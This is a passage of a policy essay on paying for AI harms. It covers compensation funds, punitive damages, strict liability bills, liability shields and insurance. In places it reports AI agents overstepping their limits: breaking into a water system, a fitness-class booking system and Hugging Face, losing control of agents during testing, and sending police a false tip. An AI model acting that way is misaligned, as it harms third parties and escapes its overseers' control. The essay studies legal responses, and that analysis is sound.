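The formula is easy to abuse. A developer that routed its $4 million through four apparently separate companies would get $12 million in public money for a project that would otherwise receive none. Several developers could also agree to support one another's favourite projects. Trout acknowledges both risks. Having a handful of well-known developers instead of thousands of small donors would make abuse easier to police, but it would also make collusion easier.

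### Punitive damages for near misses

Gabriel Weil, a law professor, would use the courts instead. In Noema's *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It*, he argues that ordinary damages cannot deter a company from causing a disaster that would bankrupt it many times over, such as an AI system killing a million people.

Weil (2024), in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, proposes charging companies for AI disasters before they happen, through punitive damages in smaller cases. Punitive damages are paid on top of compensation for the victim's loss, and American courts normally award them only for malicious or reckless behaviour. Weil would drop that requirement when a smaller accident showed that a company had risked much greater harm.

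Suppose an AI agent gets into a water company's control system and does $10 million of damage before staff stop it. Each year, the developer's systems have a 10 percent chance of causing an accident like this and a 0.1 percent chance of causing a related $1 trillion disaster, so the expected loss from the disaster is $1 billion a year. The developer would face an award for such an accident only once every ten years on average, so a court would add $10 billion to the $10 million award to make the developer bear the cost of the disaster risk. According to *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*, the aim is for companies to expect to pay roughly as much as the harm they expect to cause.

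Trout has four objections to this use of punitive damages. It would be new and might violate the constitutional right to due process. Smaller accidents that reveal a larger danger may be hard to find. Courts would improvise their estimates of the larger danger, and the estimates would vary widely. Companies might respond to such an unpredictable threat by hiring better lawyers instead of making their systems safer.

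Weil addresses estimation in a commentary for the Institute for Law & AI, arguing that any policy for reducing AI risk depends on an estimate of that risk, even an unstated one. That is correct, but it doesn't show that juries should make the estimate. A yearly survey of experts would at least give every developer the same number in advance. In the example, a developer would have a 35 percent chance of going ten years without an accident, and its founders might have sold the company by then. The award could also bankrupt the developer. If accidents like the one at the water company happened only once a century, the court would have to award $100 billion, and the original problem would return.

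Weil accepts that the plan can deter only disasters that tend to produce smaller accidents first. *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk* also acknowledges that companies might learn to prevent the small accidents without reducing the larger danger. A developer could teach its agents to stay away from water companies without changing whatever made them break into things. Weil would therefore base the award largely on whether precautions against the small accident would also have reduced the risk of the disaster, which the court would have to estimate as well.

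Trout's fee seems the better basis for a fund, because developers would pay it every year, without waiting for an accident. But near misses are the closest thing to real data on catastrophic risk, and the surveyed experts should see them. A fund could require developers to report near misses and charge a higher fee to those whose systems kept having them. Penalties for concealment would matter even more for near misses than for ordinary claims, because reporting a near miss could cost a developer far more.

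### When there is nobody left to pay

No fund can compensate for human extinction, since there would be no claimants. A fund would also fail if a disaster destroyed the government backing it, the banks holding its money and the courts enforcing its decisions. Trout notes that governments are themselves judgment-proof against such risks.

Markets can't price the risk of human extinction. An investor who sold insurance against it would collect premiums for as long as people survived and would never pay a claim. The investor could profit from even a tiny premium whether the chance of extinction was 1 in a billion or 1 in 10, so no one could infer that chance from the price.

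A charge can still discourage the risk if developers pay it beforehand. Trout describes the fee on training runs as a Pigouvian tax, which makes a company bear the cost its activity imposes on others. The tax works because the developer loses money when it takes the risk, so the government doesn't need to save the proceeds for victims and would do better to spend them on preventing the disaster.

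The rate is difficult to set. Suppose officials valued each of 8 billion lives at $1 million, well below the figure American regulators use, and ignored future generations. Extinction would then cost $8 quadrillion.

| Chance that a training run causes extinction | Tax on the run |
|---|---|
| 1 in 1 billion | $8 million |
| 1 in 1 million | $8 billion |
| 1 in 10,000 | $800 billion |

The lowest tax would hardly affect a large developer, while the highest would stop any company from starting the run. Nobody can estimate the probability well enough to say which row applies. Trout also argues that developers probably wouldn't spend more on safety if liability rose far above $200 billion, and that a higher limit would mainly lead them to do less. The public might want them to do less if a training run could kill everyone.

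A tax on risk is most useful for medium-sized risks, where a developer can afford the tax and can lower it by making its system safer. If experts believed that a training run had a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing extinction, the tax would be so high that it would amount to a ban for everyone except a company or government rich enough to pay it. Giving a regulator the power to refuse permission for such a run would be simpler and safer.

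## Should a fund replace lawsuits, add to them or give way to insurance?

Lawmakers could combine a compensation fund with the courts in several ways, or do without a fund altogether. Most proposals fit one of four arrangements:

- Sole remedy: victims can claim only from the fund, which is close to how the American vaccine programme treats side effects.
- Pay first: the fund pays victims and then recovers what it can from whoever was liable, as the American oil spill fund does.
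- Last resort: victims sue, and the fund pays only what the defendant cannot, much as Friedman would have rival developers do after a catastrophe.
- No fund: victims rely on strict liability, perhaps backed by a law that makes developers carry insurance.

Suppose a faulty medical model injures 1,000 people, who each lose $1 million. The developer has $400 million, and a court would hold it liable to all 1,000 people. Suppose also that a sole-remedy or pay-first fund covers 60 percent of each loss, while a last-resort fund pays any unpaid judgment in full.

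| Arrangement | Victims receive | Developer pays | Fund or insurer pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sole remedy | $600 million | Only its levy | $600 million |
| Pay first, with the fund first in line for the developer's money | $600 million | $400 million | $200 million |
| Pay first, with victims first in line | $1 billion | $400 million | $600 million |
| Last resort | $1 billion | $400 million | $600 million |
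| Strict liability without insurance | $400 million | $400 million | Nothing |
| Strict liability with $1 billion of compulsory insurance | $1 billion | Its premium | $1 billion |

The two pay-first rows differ because victims can sue for the 40 percent that the fund leaves unpaid. They then compete with the fund for the developer's money. Lawmakers should let victims collect before the fund does, since a fund can spread its loss over every contributor.

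The results change if victims have to prove negligence and only 250 of them can. Those 250 collect $250 million, which the developer can afford, so a last-resort fund pays nothing and the other 750 people receive nothing. A pay-first fund still pays all 1,000 people, but it takes over only the rights its claimants had, so it can recover only $150 million of the $600 million it pays out. Lawmakers therefore still have to decide when a developer is liable, even if they create a fund.

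A fund that replaces lawsuits gives developers the most predictable costs, but it gives them a reason to be careful only if each developer's levy depends on its own safety record. The other arrangements leave a developer's own money at risk until it runs out.

### The case for strict liability

The Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) argues for strict liability without a fund. The institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, compares building the most powerful models to blasting or storing explosives, activities that stay dangerous however careful the company is. It adds that victims cannot prove negligence when the evidence is inside a developer's laboratory, and that developers use contracts to push liability onto smaller firms that can't fix the model. Porcaro's *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It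 That Way* (2026) argues that American tort law already has a suitable rule for such activities.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act*, or ARCH Act, is a model bill for state legislatures. It would make developers strictly liable when a frontier model, meaning one of the most capable general-purpose models, causes any of the following:

- 100 or more deaths
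- substantial injury or illness to 500 or more people
- significant disruption of critical infrastructure
- more than $1 billion of property damage

Deaths and injuries count whether they come from one event or build up over 12 months. The bill covers any developer that has done a training run of more than 10²⁶ floating-point operations, although the drafters put that number in brackets, apparently so that each state could choose its own. A victim could collect the whole loss from any covered developer that contributed to the model, and that developer would then have to seek a share from the others. Hospitals, software firms, cloud companies and users would owe nothing under the bill, though other laws would still apply to them, and developers could not use contracts to pass the liability back to them.

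The thresholds would treat similar cases differently. Victims of a cyberattack would have to prove negligence if it did $900 million of damage, but not if it did $1.1 billion. The 12-month rule is also hard for one family to use. If a chatbot contributed to a teenager's suicide, the parents would have to show that the same developer's models had caused at least 99 other deaths within a year. They could join a class action, but somebody would still have to find the other families.

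A larger problem is that the ARCH Act doesn't require developers to carry insurance and creates no fund. The institute warns in its own summary that a single failure could do more damage than any insurer could cover, and the developer might be unable to pay either. The medical model in the example would meet the injury threshold, yet its victims would collect only 40 percent of their losses.

Weil, in *Your AI Breaks It?*, also favours strict liability but expects regulators to set insurance requirements. He objects to any rule that excuses a developer for following best practice. When a driver hits someone, a court asks whether the driver was speeding or texting, not whether the trip was worth the risk. A court would likewise ask whether a developer had run the standard safety tests, even if those tests were too weak to justify releasing the model. Under strict liability, the developer has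 to judge whether the release is worth the risk, because it pays if it judges wrongly.

Weil thinks strict liability would slow AI development only where the expected harm approached the benefits. That holds if developers collect most of the benefits, but often they won't. Suppose a model would bring the public $10 billion of benefits and cause $3 billion of harm, and its developer could charge customers only $2 billion. Under strict liability, releasing the model would leave society $7 billion better off but the developer $1 billion worse off, so the developer wouldn't release it. A subsidy, a liability limit or a fund that spread part of the cost could correct this.

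### Objections to strict liability

In October 2026, Kahn reported three objections to strict liability: it might not work, it could curtail open-source AI, and it might push AI companies into their customers' markets.

The open-source objection is serious because a developer that gives away a model's weights earns little from them and cannot control their use. The ARCH Act limits such a developer's liability to reasonably foreseeable catastrophes within five years of release. But cyberattacks are a foreseeable use of almost any model that writes good code, so the limit may protect developers less than it seems to. Choi (2026), in *Open Source AI, Open Liability AI*, replies that open-source developers deserve no special exemption. Courts once shielded charities from lawsuits because charities did good work, but have since abandoned that idea. Choi argues that donating code is no better an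 excuse for carelessness. Victims of an attack on a power grid lose as much whether the model that helped the attacker was free or paid.

The worry that developers will enter their customers' markets probably arises because strict liability can hold developers responsible for risks they don't control. Suppose a developer sells a model to a medical software firm. Under the ARCH Act, the developer would pay for a catastrophe even if the firm had designed its product badly, and could not make the firm promise to reimburse it. The developer might decide that selling medical software itself would be safer and more profitable. A pay-first fund that could recover money from both companies would give the developer less reason to do this.

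Strict liability could also keep new companies out of the market, because a large developer can survive a lawsuit that would ruin a small one. The ARCH Act mostly avoids this by covering only companies that have done a very large training run, though a growing company might hesitate to do a run that large.

The hardest objection to answer is that strict liability might not work. Victims would still have to prove causation, and Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) notes that several companies and the user may share responsibility. Weil accepts that a foreign developer may have no assets a court can reach, and that governments using AI can often claim immunity.

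Some supporters of liability want regulation as well. Marcus (2026), in *Liability, regulation, and AI's new false dichotomy*, supports making AI companies pay for damage but criticises people who treat that as a reason not to regulate them. Ramakrishnan (2026), in the Yale Journal on Regulation, concludes that supervision before harm occurs is urgently needed.

### The case for limiting liability

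Other proposals would protect developers from some lawsuits. Senator Cynthia Lummis's *Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise Act of 2025*, or RISE Act, would apply when a licensed professional, such as a doctor or lawyer, uses AI to serve a client. A client could not sue the developer over the AI's errors if the developer had published:

- a model card, which describes the model's training data, test results and limits
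- the standing instructions that shape the model's behaviour, with some trade secrets removed
- clear guidance for professionals on how the model fails and when to use it

The developer would have to update these within 30 days of releasing a new version or discovering a serious new fault. It would lose its protection if it was reckless or deliberately did wrong.

Supporters of the bill argue that professionals already have a duty to check their tools, and that uncertainty about liability discourages them from using helpful ones. Senator Lummis's office said in 2025 that the bill "doesn't create blanket immunity for AI". But the bill would excuse ordinary carelessness, because its definition of an error includes false output that a reasonable developer could foresee would cause harm.

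Suppose a developer discloses that its model gives the wrong dose for children in 1 of every 200 answers. A doctor takes reasonable care but misses one of these errors, and a child is hurt. The doctor wasn't negligent, and under such a bill the developer would be immune unless a court found it reckless, so the family would receive nothing. The case for a no-fault fund would be much stronger if Congress passed the bill.

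The RISE Act has made no visible progress since its introduction in June 2025. AIP's tracking page, *Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise (RISE) Act of 2025*, lists no cosponsors and no later action. The bill was still in the Senate Commerce Committee a year after its introduction, according to PolicySoup's *RISE Act of 2025*. It will lapse in early January 2027 unless Congress passes it first.

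California's SB 813 became law when the governor signed it on 9 September 2026, but only after major changes. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) describes an early version that would have given developers immunity from civil lawsuits if a private organisation, approved by the attorney general, had certified their AI. By July 2026, legislators had rewritten the bill around safety standards and a new state commission, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026). LegiScan's *CA SB813* shows that they changed it again before the Assembly passed it by 67 votes to 6 and the Senate by 39 to 0.

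The final law is titled "Independent verification organizations". Its sponsor, Senator Jerry McNerney, presented it as a framework for outside assessments of AI safety, according to MLex's *California legislature approves bill to assess AI safety risks* (2026). Its passage is not evidence that California has adopted the immunity in the 2025 version.

a16z's *A Guide to Crafting a Liability Regime for AI* gives an investor's case for broader limits. The venture capital firm, which backs AI start-ups, argues that the law should punish people who use AI to do harm instead of those who build general-purpose tools. It wants courts to presume that the user is liable for what an AI produces in response to a prompt, unless responsibility clearly lies with the developer.

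The presumption that the user is to blame suits a fraudster who asks a chatbot for a fake invoice, but it fits agents badly. Axios describes an Australian who asked an agent to get a place in a full fitness class. The agent allegedly hacked the booking system and removed somebody else. It seems wrong to start by blaming the user, who did not ask the agent to hack anything.

The firm also wants each defendant to pay only for its own share of the blame. Suppose a patient loses $10 million, and a court finds a developer 20 percent responsible and a bankrupt software company 80 percent responsible. Under a16z's rule, the patient would collect $2 million. Under the ARCH Act's rule, a victim could collect the full amount from any one covered developer. A last-resort fund could be a compromise, with the developer paying its $2 million and the fund paying the other $8 million.

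a16z also suggests capping damages and setting a final deadline for lawsuits, and cites the vaccine programme as one of its models. But Congress gave injured families a compensation fund when it limited their right to sue. The a16z proposal has no fund, so it leaves out the part of the programme that helped victims.

The main objection to all these proposals is that they would protect developers before anyone could measure whether their systems were safe. Even the Reason Foundation's *California's Senate Bill 813 is a novel approach to AI safety* warned lawmakers against settling too early on what the rules should be and who should certify compliance. Weil points out that Anthropic itself told California legislators that best practices for AI safety were still a matter of original research. A certificate can show that a developer passed today's tests, but nobody yet knows how well those tests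 predict injuries.

One a16z proposal would protect developers from extra liability for promptly reporting a model's failures to a federal agency. This would help a fund, which needs such reports to set its prices, and it would not excuse the failures themselves.

### What insurers will cover now

Arrangements without a fund depend on insurance, and insurers currently cover some AI risks much more readily than others. The table shows Leung and colleagues' findings on the market in spring 2026.

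| Risk | What insurers offered |
|---|---|
| Invented answers, known as hallucinations | Cover from several specialist insurers |
| Copyright infringement | Some of the widest cover of any AI risk |
| Loss of accuracy as the world changes | Performance guarantees, notably from Munich Re |
| Deepfake fraud | Cover for response costs; stolen money may depend on the wording of a crime policy |
| Employees using AI without permission | No advertised cover and several exclusions |
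| One model failing at many companies | No product for the combined loss |

Leung and colleagues recorded insurers' positions on 461 combinations of risk and product. Insurers advertised cover in 53 percent of these, excluded it in 20 percent and left it unclear in 28 percent. These figures come from marketing and published exclusions, so they don't show how often insurers would pay. If a policy doesn't mention AI, a company may not find out whether it has cover until after it makes a claim.

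Since January 2026, American insurers have been able to add a standard exclusion for generative AI to their general liability policies. The insurer W. R. Berkley filed a much broader exclusion, which Leung and colleagues matched to 39 of their 55 AI threats. Specialist AI policies remain small. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company offers up to $50 million in coverage and Armilla up to $25 million. Together, these limits equal only 7.5 percent of the ARCH Act's $1 billion threshold for property damage.

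Insurers also don't necessarily cover what goes wrong most often. Leung and colleagues' companion study matched the same threats to 3,054 public incidents. Deepfake fraud was the most frequent recent problem, but only three products covered it. Seven covered loss of accuracy, which had no recorded incidents. Companies may notice a loss of accuracy without reporting it, so the lack of incidents is weak evidence that this cover is useless. But the mismatch suggests that lawmakers can't rely on the insurance market to reach the people AI injures most often.

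### A narrow insurance mandate

Trout thinks lawmakers could make insurance work for catastrophes but warns against a law that would, for example, require thousands of AI companies to carry $100 million in coverage each and let insurers choose what to exclude. Insurers would compete by charging too little, exclude the worst disasters and wait for claims to come in before learning about the rest. The largest developers would insure themselves through captives, which are insurers they own.

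Trout would instead require only the few developers at the frontier to each carry about $2 billion or more in insurance for specified catastrophes. Policies could not exclude attacks on critical infrastructure, chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear harm, or widespread failures of AI agents. The insurer could not be a captive and would need a high rating for financial strength.

Trout expected insurers to charge 6 to 10 percent of the amount covered each year for smaller policies. At that rate, $2 billion of cover would cost a developer $120 million to $200 million a year. Insurers would probably refuse to sell that much cover, so Trout would encourage developers to form a mutual insurer, which could borrow engineers from its members and return any surplus to them. If the developers failed to agree, the government could force insurers to cover them jointly, at a higher price. Trout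 considers the mutual better because its members would all benefit from preventing losses.

Trout's mandate would work best with strict liability. Under negligence law, a court often compares a company with the rest of its industry. A single insurer that covered every major developer could reduce its claims by keeping industry standards low, because fewer companies would fall short of them. Under strict liability, the insurer would have to prevent harm to reduce its claims. The two proposals therefore complement each other, since the ARCH Act supplies a clear rule on who is liable and Trout's mandate supplies the money to pay.

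Trout is much harsher about national compensation funds, which he says create the worst moral hazard and do nothing to make companies safer. He gives the American oil spill fund as an example. His criticism is fair when applied to the fund's flat tax, but he overlooks the fund's power to recover money from polluters. Trout accepts that such funds are reasonable alongside strict regulation.

The mandate would also do nothing for a patient who received the wrong dose or a customer whose AI agent bought a $10,000 holiday, and $2 billion would cover only 0.2 percent of a $1 trillion disaster. A pay-first fund suits smaller injuries better, while a mutual could cover catastrophes up to its limit. Neither could replace a state backstop for the largest losses.

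### What a court can do that a fund cannot

On 16 November 2026, California sued OpenAI over its agents' break-in at Hugging Face. *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* (California Attorney General's Office, 2026) alleges that the company misled and endangered the public by testing dangerous models without adequate safeguards. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that at least eight other states were already suing OpenAI over its chatbot.

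If Hugging Face had claimed $5 million from a no-fault fund instead, the fund's staff would have confirmed that OpenAI's agents caused the damage, checked the cost and paid. They would not have needed to ask whether OpenAI had ignored earlier warnings or its agents had escaped before.

A court can ask both questions and compel answers. According to the complaint, OpenAI admitted to the attorney general that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The state had served a subpoena in September (California Attorney General's Office, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026), and the complaint accuses the company of responding mainly with public information and redacted messages. Lawmakers could give a fund similar powers, but its staff would have little reason to investigate an incident that produced no claim.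 For example, an Anthropic agent sent Philadelphia police a false tip about a murder. The police treated it as spam, and Kahn describes no loss that anyone could have claimed for.

A court can also order a company to change. California wants a judge to make OpenAI alter its practices and give up any profits it made from the alleged wrongdoing. A fund could charge a careless developer more, but a rich developer might pay and carry on as before. If releasing a model early earned $500 million and raised the levy by $50 million, the levy alone would not stop the developer from releasing it early.

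Finally, a court can decide who was to blame. California calls the break-in entirely foreseeable. OpenAI says the state has singled it out over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. It also says it has since published technical reports and strengthened its safeguards. A no-fault fund would pay Hugging Face without determining who was to blame, although the answer matters to customers, regulators and other developers.

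The lawsuit has weaknesses too. No judge has ruled on the allegations yet, the case could take years, and a settlement might end it without any findings. The complaint focuses on OpenAI's conduct and profits, so Hugging Face may need a separate claim to recover its losses.

Lawmakers could get some of the benefits of both by barring private claims for damages that the fund had paid in full, while letting attorneys general sue for penalties and court orders. a16z also prefers that public officials bring many of these cases, because it thinks they would file fewer weak ones. But officials have limited budgets and may be reluctant to sue a major local employer. Families should therefore keep the right to sue over deaths and serious injuries, even if a fund has paid part of their loss.
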